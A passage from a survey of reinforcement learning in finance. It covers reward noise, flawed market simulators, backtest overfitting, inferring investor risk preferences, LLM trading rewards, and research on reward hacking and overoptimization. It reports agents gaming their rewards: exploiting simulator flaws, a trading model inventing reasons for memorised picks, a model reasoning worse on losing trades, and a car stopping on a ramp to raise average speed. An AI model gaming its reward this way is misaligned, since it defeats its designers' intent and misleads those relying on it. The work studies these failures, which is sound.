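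The critic explained about 93% of the variation in returns, so it would have been easy to miss that it ranked nearby actions almost at random. Each of the 120 comparisons was between two actions that differed by 20 units of speed for one step, which changes the broker's stock by only 20/5,000 = 0.004 units. In 49 comparisons, 32 simulations per action were too few to show which action was better. In the other 71, the critic ranked the two actions correctly 49.3% of the time.

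Wong and Campajola then tried potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. They used the exact value function of the solution as the potential. Each step's expected reward then depends only on how far the action is from the best one, so in principle the agent no longer needs to look ahead. The average payoff rose by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14. Shaping also made each step's reward about 75% more variable, presumably because the potential jumps with every random order.

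PPO was also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 does not change which policy is best, but it lowered the average payoff from about −6 to −35.

In a harder version of the game, the broker could not see the informed trader's signal, stock or current orders. A controller built on the model's equations still earned 0.1297, within 0.001 of what the solution earned with full information. After each step, it calculated the informed trader's order from the change in the broker's stock, inferred the signal from that order, and treated its estimates as correct. The broker's observations therefore contained enough information to trade well, but the two PPO agents in this version lost 21.7 and 24.1. However, the controller relied on the exact equations of the market, which no real broker knows.

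### How much noise real returns contain

Agents in real markets cannot remove the unpredictable part of price moves from their rewards, because they do not know which part that is. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a daily ratio of $0.5/\sqrt{252}$, or 0.03, so its random daily variation is about 32 times its average daily gain. Over $y$ years, the average gain is $0.5\sqrt{y}$ standard errors above zero. Being 99.9% confident that the strategy is better than noise requires about 3.3 standard errors, which takes 43 years of data. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) gives the same figure.

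The same noise affects training. PPO and related algorithms estimate the direction in which to change the policy, known as the gradient, from sampled returns. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) measures the quality of such an estimate $\hat g$ by its noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat g)}{\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2}$$

$\nabla J$ is the true gradient. Averaging over $n$ independent attempts divides the ratio by $n$, so if one attempt has a ratio of 1,000, the noise is still as large as the signal after 1,000 attempts. A simulator can generate that many attempts, but the historical record contains only one sequence of events.

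### Prices that do not react

Errors in a market simulator cause errors in the reward. The most common kind of simulator replays historical data and matches the agent's orders against recorded ones, but the recorded traders never respond to the agent. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) acknowledged this limitation, and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) still accepts it to keep the simulation simple.

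*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the effect with an agent that bought steadily for five minutes and accounted for about 70% of the traded volume. In the replay, the price rose while the agent used up the waiting sell orders, then quickly fell back to its historical path. In real markets, much of the increase would have lasted. An agent trained on replay could therefore learn to buy in large bursts and wait briefly for the price to fall back.

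Real impact grows roughly with the square root of the order's size. Abbade and Costa give the rule as:

$$I = Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{Q/V}$$

$Q$ is the size of the whole order, $V$ the average daily volume, $\sigma$ the daily volatility and $Y$ a constant between about 0.5 and 1. With $Y = 1$ and a volatility of 2%, buying 10% of a day's volume pushes the price up by 0.63%. If the price follows this rule throughout the order, the buyer pays 0.42% extra on average. Suppose a signal precedes a rise of 0.3% in historical prices. A backtest with a flat fee of 0.1% would show a gain of 0.2%, but a real order of this size would lose 0.12% before the cost of selling.

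Abbade and Costa's comparison of a flat 0.1% fee with Almgren-Chriss impact costs covered five algorithms. When the agents chose portfolio weights for NASDAQ 100 stocks, their total returns on later data were:

| Algorithm | Flat fee | Impact costs |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | about 30% | about 30% |
| PPO | 31% | 28% |
| DDPG | 28% | 27% |
| SAC | 30% | 29% |
| TD3 | 26% | 32% |

TD3's return went from worst to best, and the other returns changed by three points or less. TD3 also traded slightly more with impact costs, at 1.77% of the portfolio a day compared with 1.51% without them. When the agents could borrow and bet on falling prices, impact costs raised DDPG's Sharpe ratio from −2.1 to 0.3 but lowered SAC's from −0.5 to −1.2.

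The fall in trading described earlier, from 19% of the portfolio a day to 1%, came from a TD3 agent with default settings in a third version, where agents bought and sold individual stocks. After tuning, TD3's turnover there was 4% with the flat fee and 3% with impact costs. The untuned agent's costs fell from $200,000 a day to $8,000, or from roughly $10,500 to $8,000 per percentage point of turnover, so trading did not become more expensive on average. Impact costs probably reduced its trading by making large orders disproportionately expensive, which a flat fee can't do. They did not always prevent excessive trading, though. An untuned PPO agent's turnover rose from 2.2% to 7.9% during training.

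Abbade and Costa trained and tested each agent with the same cost model. Charging realistic costs to an agent trained with a flat fee would show more directly how much money an agent loses by training in the wrong simulator.

### Simulators that learn to react

Researchers can train a network on historical orders to generate new ones in response to the agent, instead of choosing a cost formula. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five such networks on five stocks. They fed in large orders, split into 100 small pieces, and measured how the generated price responded. They repeated each run with the agent's orders hidden from the network to separate the network's reaction from the mechanical effect of using up waiting orders.

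All the networks produced some impact without being trained to. But impact grew with order size raised to a power between 0.63 and 1.21, compared with about 0.5 in real markets. Quadrupling an order quadruples its impact if the power is 1, but only doubles it if the power is 0.5. An agent trained in such a market could become too reluctant to place large orders. The impact also did not fade after trading stopped, whereas real impact falls to about half its peak after ten times the order's duration. The simulated agent would therefore gain too little from waiting between orders.

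*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) describes a simulator that explicitly models the market's reaction to trades. It keeps a running total of recent buying and selling, gradually giving older trades less weight, and this total influences later orders. The simulator reproduces two features of real markets: price impact grows more and more slowly, and it partly reverses. Whether a strategy made money in the simulator depended heavily on the details of how it placed its orders.

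### Profits from a simulator's mistakes

An agent can exploit a simulator that reacts in the wrong way. The network that Coletta and colleagues studied had learned that prices tend to rise when there are more waiting buy orders than sell orders, which is a real pattern, but it relied on this pattern too heavily. The researchers wrote a strategy that kept a buy order for 200 shares just below the best price, along with a much smaller sell order. The network responded to the imbalance by generating orders that pushed the price up. After ten minutes, the strategy sold its accumulated shares at a profit.

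Another strategy exploited how the simulator set prices. The network priced each new sell order relative to the lowest existing one. If the lowest offer was $101 and the agent offered a few shares at $99, later sell orders also arrived about $2 lower. The agent could sell a larger amount and profit as the price fell.

Coletta and colleagues then trained a simple reinforcement learning agent that saw only its own stock and the spread. It learned to combine the imbalance trick with a basic market-making strategy that was also unrealistically profitable. Its reward was ordinary trading profit, and nobody had told it about the flaws. Giving the network more information about the market made the known strategies less profitable but did not eliminate them. Coletta and colleagues recommend using such strategies to test a simulator and prefer one that makes profits too hard to earn.

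Hedging agents can exploit a simpler error, an average upward or downward movement in simulated prices, called drift. Ten years of rising share prices can teach a simulator that shares nearly always go up. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging*, a follow-up to the 2019 paper on the method, show that an agent trained in such a market learns a mixture of a true hedge and a bet on the drift. Under one common measure of risk and without trading costs, the two parts simply add up:

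$$a_{\text{learned}} = a_{\text{hedge}} + a_{\text{bet}}$$

Their remedy starts by training an agent that has nothing to hedge, so any position it takes is a bet on simulated price movements. The method then gives less weight to simulated paths where this agent did well and more to those where it did badly. For example, if a price has a 55% chance of rising by 1 and otherwise falls by 1, the rising paths get a weight of 0.91 and the falling ones 1.11, which makes the average movement zero. With trading costs, some drift remains, but it is too small to cover the cost of a trade.

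Buehler and colleagues trained one hedging agent on the original paths and a second on the reweighted ones. When they shifted the simulated market slightly against the first agent's bets, that agent's results became much worse, while the second agent's hardly changed. *Multi-Asset Spot and Option Market Simulation* (2021) instead builds zero drift into the simulator from the start. Both approaches suit hedging, but a portfolio agent is supposed to earn the long-run return on shares, so removing all drift would also remove what it needs to learn.

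### The best of many worthless strategies

Even perfectly accurate historical data can mislead a designer who tries many agents and keeps the best, a problem called backtest overfitting. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is 0 is roughly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it has a 16% chance of exceeding 1. Among ten independent strategies like this, the chance that at least one exceeds 1 is $1 - 0.84^{10}$, or about 82%.

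Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected best ratio among $N$ worthless strategies over $y$ years:

$$\text{SR}_{\text{best}} \approx \frac{0.423\,z\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) + 0.577\,z\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{Ne}\right)}{\sqrt{y}}$$

Here $z(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. The formula gives:

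| Strategies tried | One year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

A reinforcement learning project can easily reach 100 trials, because each reward weight, random seed, network size and saved version of the agent tested is another chance to get a good result by luck. Bailey and colleagues found that when past returns affect later ones, overfitted strategies lose money on average instead of breaking even.

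Reserving a final test period helps only if designers keep it out of the search. Abbade and Costa reserved data from 2025 onwards, but their test period covers the last tenth of 16 years, so it begins around the middle of 2024 and appears to overlap with the data they used for tuning. The test period is also only 1.6 years long, which gives a Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 0.8. Many studies do not report basic precautions. Among 80 studies of trading agents built on language models, Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, found that 50 reported splitting their data consistently by time and 47 reported explicit trading costs.

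The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of trials. It estimates how confidently one can say that a result beats the luckiest worthless strategy:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\text{SR} - \text{SR}_{\text{best}})\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - k_3\,\text{SR} + \frac{k_4 - 1}{4}\,\text{SR}^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $T$ is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period. The skewness $k_3$ and kurtosis $k_4$ adjust for lopsided and extreme returns. A value of 0.5 means that the strategy did only as well as expected from the luckiest worthless strategy.

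*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) reports a value of 0.423 for the best of 901 strategies that traded one pair of shares, so luck could easily explain the result. With 545 logged trials and a 139-day test, the hurdle in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and no strategy came close. Counting every trial can be too strict, since two agents with slightly different settings may trade almost identically. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an estimated number of independent trials.

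Another correction estimates how often the agent that performs best on one part of the data falls below the median on the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies this to agents with different training settings. If the data is divided into four blocks, there are six ways to use two blocks to select the best agent and the other two to test it. If the selected agent ranks in the bottom half on the test blocks in five of the six cases, the estimated probability of overfitting is 83%, and the designer should probably reject the agent.

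Gort and colleagues found that less overfitted agents earned more than both heavily overfitted ones and a market index, but their test lasted only two months. The agents' trading rules also made them sell everything when market volatility was high. This may explain much of their advantage over the index, because the market crashed twice during the test.

None of these corrections detects a faulty simulator. A strategy that relies on prices not reacting to its trades will also pass a test on new historical data, because those prices don't react either. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that the same strategy can produce different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, even after it has passed every test for overfitting.

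### Finding the cause

To tell these failures from a misspecified reward, a designer can first calculate the training reward of a policy the client would prefer, such as a simple trading rule. If that policy earns more reward than the trained agent, the agent has failed to learn, as in the broker game. If it earns less, the reward, the simulator or the sample of data may be at fault.

Testing an agent on new data from the same simulator can reveal overfitting, because an agent that was only lucky should lose most of its advantage. An agent that exploits the simulator's flaws should keep its advantage on the new data but lose it in a different simulator or in real trading. Designers can safely check fees and fill prices with small real trades, but these reveal little about market impact, so they also have to compare predicted and actual costs as orders grow.

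*Trade-R1* (2026), which trains a language model to trade, describes learning from lucky returns as a route to reward hacking. Luck still needs a different remedy from a reward that ranks strategies wrongly, because more data can correct for luck but not for the faulty reward.

The earlier example of selling insurance against market crashes shows how to separate the two. If the training data contain no crash, an agent will choose to sell insurance whether its reward is profit or log growth. The designer can add crashes at their true frequency and retrain. An agent rewarded for profit will keep selling insurance, because that still has the higher average profit. An agent rewarded for log growth should switch to the cautious strategy, which has average log growth of 0.3% a month, against only 0.07% for selling insurance.

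## Investor preferences and judged reasoning in financial agents

Rewarding an agent for log growth steers it away from selling crash insurance, but applies the same attitude to risk to every client. Someone who retires next year may want much less risk than a university endowment. Profit figures don't show how much risk a client wants, so designers have to ask clients or infer it from what they do.

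### Learning risk tolerance from an investor's choices

Robo-advisers, programs that manage portfolios for retail investors, usually give clients an online questionnaire. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that the answers are unreliable. People accept more risk in hypothetical questions than with real money. When researchers gave the same investors six standard questionnaires, the results were only weakly correlated.

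Alsabah and colleagues propose a program that learns from actual choices. Each month it either picks a portfolio itself or asks the investor to pick one. It assumes that the investor has a mean-variance objective. The weight on variance, $\theta$, is the investor's risk aversion, which may differ between calm, average and volatile markets. Each value of $\theta$ has one best portfolio, so a choice reveals it. If the investor puts a share $w$ of the money in stocks, then

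$$\theta = \frac{\mu - r_f}{2\,w\,\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return on stocks, $\sigma$ their volatility and $r_f$ the interest rate. In the average market, stocks return 0.875% a month with a volatility of 4%, and the interest rate is 0.2%. Someone who puts 40% in stocks therefore has a $\theta$ of about 5.3.

Investors make mistakes, so the program averages the $\theta$ values implied by several choices. In the simulations, a choice could imply a $\theta$ up to 3 above or below the true one. The program asked five times in each kind of market, and each question cost the investor 0.08% of the account, the value of an hour's work for a typical client.

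Within about two years the program did almost as well as one given $\theta$ from the start. Five answers are far too few to find $\theta$ exactly. Being 95% sure of the exact value could take up to about 25,000 answers per market state, according to a general bound in the paper. But small errors cost the investor little. If the true value is 5.3 and the program estimates 4.5, a typical error after five answers, it puts 47% in stocks instead of 40%. That costs the investor the equivalent of 0.004% a month, much less than another question would.

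The program also did better than simulated investors who chose alone, even when no cost was assigned to their time, because averaging cancelled out the investors' mistakes. This result depends on investors being right on average in each kind of market. If the investor with a $\theta$ of 5.3 panics whenever markets become volatile and cuts the stock holding from 40% to 30%, the program infers a $\theta$ of 7 for volatile markets. From then on, it makes the same cut on the investor's behalf.

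The program also cannot distinguish dislike of risk from pessimism by observing an investor's choices. An investor with a $\theta$ of 5.3 should hold 30% in stocks if they expect stocks to beat the interest rate by only three quarters as much as the program expects. Alsabah and colleagues note that their analysis extends to investors who consistently misjudge their own risk aversion, but the program would have to know the size of the error, which it cannot learn from the choices alone.

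The researchers let $\theta$ vary with the market partly because clients of Betterment, a large robo-adviser, tend to take more risk after strong markets. But they also cite a study that treats trend chasing as a bias and reports that robo-advice reduced it. A program that interprets trend chasing as a preference would preserve it. A client could instead decide during a calm market what the program should do in a crash, but people tend to answer such hypothetical questions too boldly.

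Comparisons are another way to learn these preferences. *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024) models an investor's expected utility from pairwise comparisons, much as researchers use comparisons to learn rewards for robots.

### Inferring goals from portfolio histories

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a record of what someone did. Halperin and colleagues point out that infinitely many rewards fit any record, including every version of the same reward with potential-based shaping added. Researchers usually narrow the choice by assuming that the person acted almost optimally, an assumption Halperin and colleagues call "hardly appropriate in finance".

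Dixon and Halperin (2020), in *G-Learner and GIRL*, apply the idea to retirement saving. In a simplified form, the saver's reward for each quarter is:

$$R_t = -c_t - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat P_{t+1} - V_{t+1})^2\big] - \omega\,\lVert u_t \rVert^2$$

The saver pays in $c_t$, makes trades $u_t$ and wants the portfolio's value $V_{t+1}$ to reach a target, which is itself a mixture of a benchmark $B_t$ and growth from the current value:

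$$\hat P_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,B_t + \rho\,\eta\,V_t$$

The method, GIRL, assumes that the saver is more likely to choose an action the better it is. It then finds the values of $\lambda$, $\omega$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ that make the recorded trades most likely. The squared penalty also applies when the saver beats the target, so Dixon and Halperin suggest setting the target well above what the portfolio is likely to reach.

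They tested GIRL on a simulated saver with 99 stocks and a bond over 30 quarters. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal* (2025) ran a similar test with different values:

| Parameter | True (2020) | Inferred (2020) | True (2025) | Inferred (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$, weight on missing the target | 0.001 | 0.000987 | 0.002 | 0.0012 |
| $\omega$, cost of trading | 0.15 | 0.149 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
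| $\eta$, desired growth factor | 1.01 | 1.0912 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| $\rho$, weight on the current portfolio | 0.4 | 0.406 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Dixon and Halperin describe the inferred values as close to the true ones, but in their test the true $\eta$ means growth of 1% a quarter, while the inferred one means 9%, or about 42% a year. In the 2025 test, the inferred $\lambda$ was 40% too low. In both tests, the inferred reward still led to nearly the same portfolio performance as the true one. GIRL may therefore be good enough for imitating a saver but less reliable for finding out what the saver wants. This could matter if an adviser used the inferred goal in a different market.

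Both tests also used simulated savers who followed the assumed reward. If a real saver sold in a panic, GIRL would still return the four parameter values that make the sale most likely. These might include a high $\rho$, which would mean that the saver's target falls whenever the portfolio does.

A reward can be learned from ranked behaviour without assuming that the behaviour is near-optimal. Halperin and colleagues describe a 2022 project that ranked funds by past performance and used the fund managers' trades to learn a reward that agreed with the ranking. A second agent then used this reward to recommend changes to the funds' holdings. Because the ranking came from market results, the reward may partly reflect which managers were lucky.

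Halperin and colleagues also suggest applying RLHF directly. A portfolio manager would rank several trades proposed by an agent, and a reward model would learn the manager's attitude to risk from the rankings. They report no experiment testing this idea.

### Language models trained on labels or market returns

Some financial language models do use preference training, but for a different purpose. They read news about a company and rate it as positive, neutral or negative. A trading rule then buys the companies with the best ratings and bets against those with the worst. Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2025), in *FinDPO*, trained such a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a text $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training lowers this penalty:

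$$-\ln\,\text{logistic}\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The penalty has the same form as the one for a Bradley-Terry reward model, except that $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log probability replaces its reward.

In the preference pairs used by Iacovides and colleagues, the preferred answer was the text's existing label, and the rejected one was either the model's own mistake or a random wrong label. Nobody compared two answers to produce the pairs, although Iacovides and colleagues describe the model as aligned with human preferences. Of the 32,970 labelled texts, 16 experts had annotated 4,840, another 11,930 were annotated tweets, and a GPT model had labelled the remaining 16,200, almost half. The labels describe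 only the tone of a text, not how much risk a client would accept.

In a simulation on US stocks, following the model's ratings returned 67% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, after trading costs of 0.05%. The researchers started from the language model Llama 3, which was released after the 2015 to 2021 period that the news came from. Its training data may therefore include what later happened to these companies.

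Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026), in *FinSMART*, replaced the labels with market returns. A stock counts as clearly up if it rose on the day of the article and beat the S&P 500 by more than 0.5 percentage points, and as clearly down in the opposite case. The rewards are:

| Model's rating | Stock clearly up | Stock clearly down | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Neutral | −1 | −1 | +0.1 |
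| Negative | −1.5 | +2 | −1 |

These numbers also determine how readily the model should choose a positive or negative rating over a neutral one. Suppose a stock has a 25% chance of being clearly up, a 25% chance of being clearly down and a 50% chance of neither. A neutral rating earns −0.45 on average, while a positive or negative one earns −0.375. A model that cannot predict the direction therefore earns more on average by guessing positive or negative than by staying neutral. The researchers made the rewards uneven to stop the model from rating everything neutral, but they did not base the numbers on any investor's preferences.

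They report cumulative trading returns 220% higher than those of the best earlier model. However, because training uses same-day returns and some articles report a price move that has already happened, the model may partly learn to recognise old news.

### Judging the reasoning behind a trade

People could also judge whether a trade was made for good reasons, since a single profit may be luck. Reading thousands of explanations would take them too long, so *Trade-R1*, released in January 2026, uses a language model as the judge.

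The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to pick Chinese stocks from a daily summary of news and market data. Each prompt also specified one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. The basic reward $r$ was the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the market index's return, after trading costs. For each prompt the model wrote eight answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

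The judge scores whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The average of the three scores, $s$, runs from 0 to 1. Before the judge scores anything, a separate step selects the passages about the chosen stocks, which cuts the judge's input by about two thirds. With the full text instead, the best variant's return on the Chinese market fell from 37.8% to 26.5%.

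Training on returns alone raised the model's return on Chinese stocks from 32.6% to 37.6%, but its score for grounded reasoning fell from 0.90 to 0.44 and its rate of hallucinated (made-up) claims rose from 2% to 23%. On US stocks, which were not in the training data, it earned 12.6%, while the untrained model earned 16.9%. *Trade-R1* attributes these results to reward hacking, in which the model memorised stocks that had done well and invented reasons to buy them. The weaker US result could also come from ordinary overfitting to the Chinese market.

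An obvious repair is to multiply the return by the judge's score, so that the reward is $r \cdot s$. This works for gains but backfires for losses, because a low score shrinks the loss. The model learned to reason worse on losing trades, where its average score was 0.578, compared with 0.711 on profitable ones. The asymmetric rule in *Trade-R1* avoids this:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5 + s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2 - s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

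For a gain or loss of 4%, the two rules give:

| Rule | Gain, $s=0.2$ | Gain, $s=0.9$ | Loss, $s=0.2$ | Loss, $s=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.8 | 3.6 | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| Asymmetric rule | 2.8 | 5.6 | −7.2 | −4.4 |

Under the asymmetric rule, better reasoning adds 2.8 points in both cases. The model's average score on losing trades was 0.966. The researchers also tried a fixed bonus for reasoning, $r + 2s$, which does not depend on the size of the return. The results from July to October 2025, averaged over five runs for each trained model, were:

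| Portfolio | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Sharpe ratio, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | 3.31 | – | 10.4% | 2.42 |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 2.79 | 0.90 | 16.9% | 2.18 |
| Returns only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 0.44 | 12.6% | 1.71 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.96 | 11.4% | 1.47 |
| Asymmetric rule | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.97 | 15.3% | 1.95 |

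The asymmetric rule clearly kept the reasoning score high on Chinese stocks without reducing returns. The evidence that it helps in a new market is weaker. On US stocks, the model trained with this rule had the highest return of the trained variants, but a lower return than the untrained model. US returns also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points for the asymmetric rule, so its lead over training on returns alone could be chance. More runs would not settle this, because every run covers the same four months, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods. Both markets rose during that time, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would behave in a crash.

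The reasoning scores are also hard to interpret because training directly maximised them. A score of 0.97 may partly reflect the model learning what this particular judge rewards. The researchers stopped training at a preset point and acknowledge that a longer run might teach the model to fool the judge. Having people read a sample of the explanations would be a fairer test.

None of these rewards includes a client's tolerance for risk. In both markets, the index had a higher Sharpe ratio than every trained variant. Its largest fall in the Chinese test was 4.2%, compared with 12.0% for the asymmetric rule. That rule may encourage gambling. With a perfect reasoning score, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and leaves losses unchanged, so an even chance of gaining or losing 10% has an expected reward of 2.5 instead of zero. The fixed bonus led to an equally large fall, so this effect may not explain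 the asymmetric rule's fall. A designer could subtract a risk penalty based on the client's own $\theta$, but *Trade-R1* does not test this.

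## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect reward

A longer training run might have taught the trading model in *Trade-R1* to fool the judge that scored its reasoning. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Since 2022, researchers have worked out in theory when this can happen to a reward, and have measured how it happens in simulated tasks and language models.

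### When two rewards never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

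A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return. Ties do not count as disagreement, so a constant reward is unhackable with any other reward. Two rewards that rank all policies identically are also unhackable, but neither case is much use to a designer.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom:

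| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Clean the attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin and clean the attic on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the robot has to choose a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because any increase in the proxy adds at least one room and ignoring the kitchen loses at most one. Allowing random policies makes the same proxy hackable. The coin toss earns more proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

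Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the policy's occupancy measure, a discounted count of how often it takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the space of possible occupancy measures, each reward increases fastest in one direction. If that direction differs between two rewards, some direction raises one reward and lowers the other. When the agent can vary its action probabilities slightly in any way, it can take a small step in that direction.

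Restricting the agent to good policies does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and kitchen every day and the bedroom on nine days out of ten, which gives a proxy reward of 1.9 and a true reward of 2.9. If it instead cleans the bedroom every day but stops cleaning the kitchen, the proxy reward rises to 2 and the true reward falls to 2. The theorem still applies if the agent uses only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

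Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies changes the result. As long as the list contains two policies with different occupancy measures, every true reward has some useful unhackable proxy, though it can be hard to find. If the robot must choose between fixed sets of rooms, a proxy that counts only the attic ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Equal weights for the three rooms are safe if the owner values them at 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the last value is 3.

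The definition is very strict because it counts any reversal, however small, even between two policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### Stronger agents and sudden shifts

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, altered the rewards in four simulators and trained agents of different strengths on them. The agents controlled self-driving cars among human drivers, set social distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The main measure of strength was the size of the agent's network:

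| Task | Change to the reward | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
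| COVID-19 | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Yes | No |

The clearest failure involved a self-driving car that had to merge onto a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, including its own. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If the self-driving car merges and everyone slows to 27, the average is 27. If it stops on the ramp forever, its passengers are stuck, but the average is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6. Agents with small networks learned to merge, while those with larger networks learned to stop. The change was abrupt, so it would have been hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

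Other ways of strengthening optimisation had similar effects. Letting the cars control their acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm, but longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

The insulin and COVID-19 results are less convincing examples of failure. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive, and many patients would prefer that trade-off. The larger COVID-19 agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored badly only because the true reward included a political cost.

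A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not prevent hacking. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a simple model that helps explain this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of true quality $q$ and an irrelevant feature $s$:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)\,s$$

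Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8. An answer with a quality of 0.9 and none of the irrelevant feature scores 0.72, while one with a quality of 0.7 and a feature value of 1 scores 0.76. An agent that searches widely enough to find the second answer will choose it, even though most of the reward measures quality.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether anomaly detectors could spot the bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Given one bad and one acceptable policy, the detectors gave the bad one the higher anomaly score between 45% and 89% of the time, depending on the task. Random guessing would pick the bad one 50% of the time, and each detector did so less than 60% of the time on at least one task.

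*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports better detection in a larger study of 15 environments. Its six detectors together found 81.7% of hacking episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were real cases. However, two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which is often unavailable after deployment. Hacking was less common when the reward matched the true objective more closely. The best mitigation cut the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%.

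### How far a policy can safely move

Researchers can measure the effect of optimisation more precisely in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs of answers ranked by the large model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the score from the large model, which they treated as the true reward.

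They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting policy $\pi_0$ by the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the new to old probabilities of the answers $y$ that the new policy gives. The researchers used PPO and a simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ has a KL of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for the best of 100.

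With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the true reward well:

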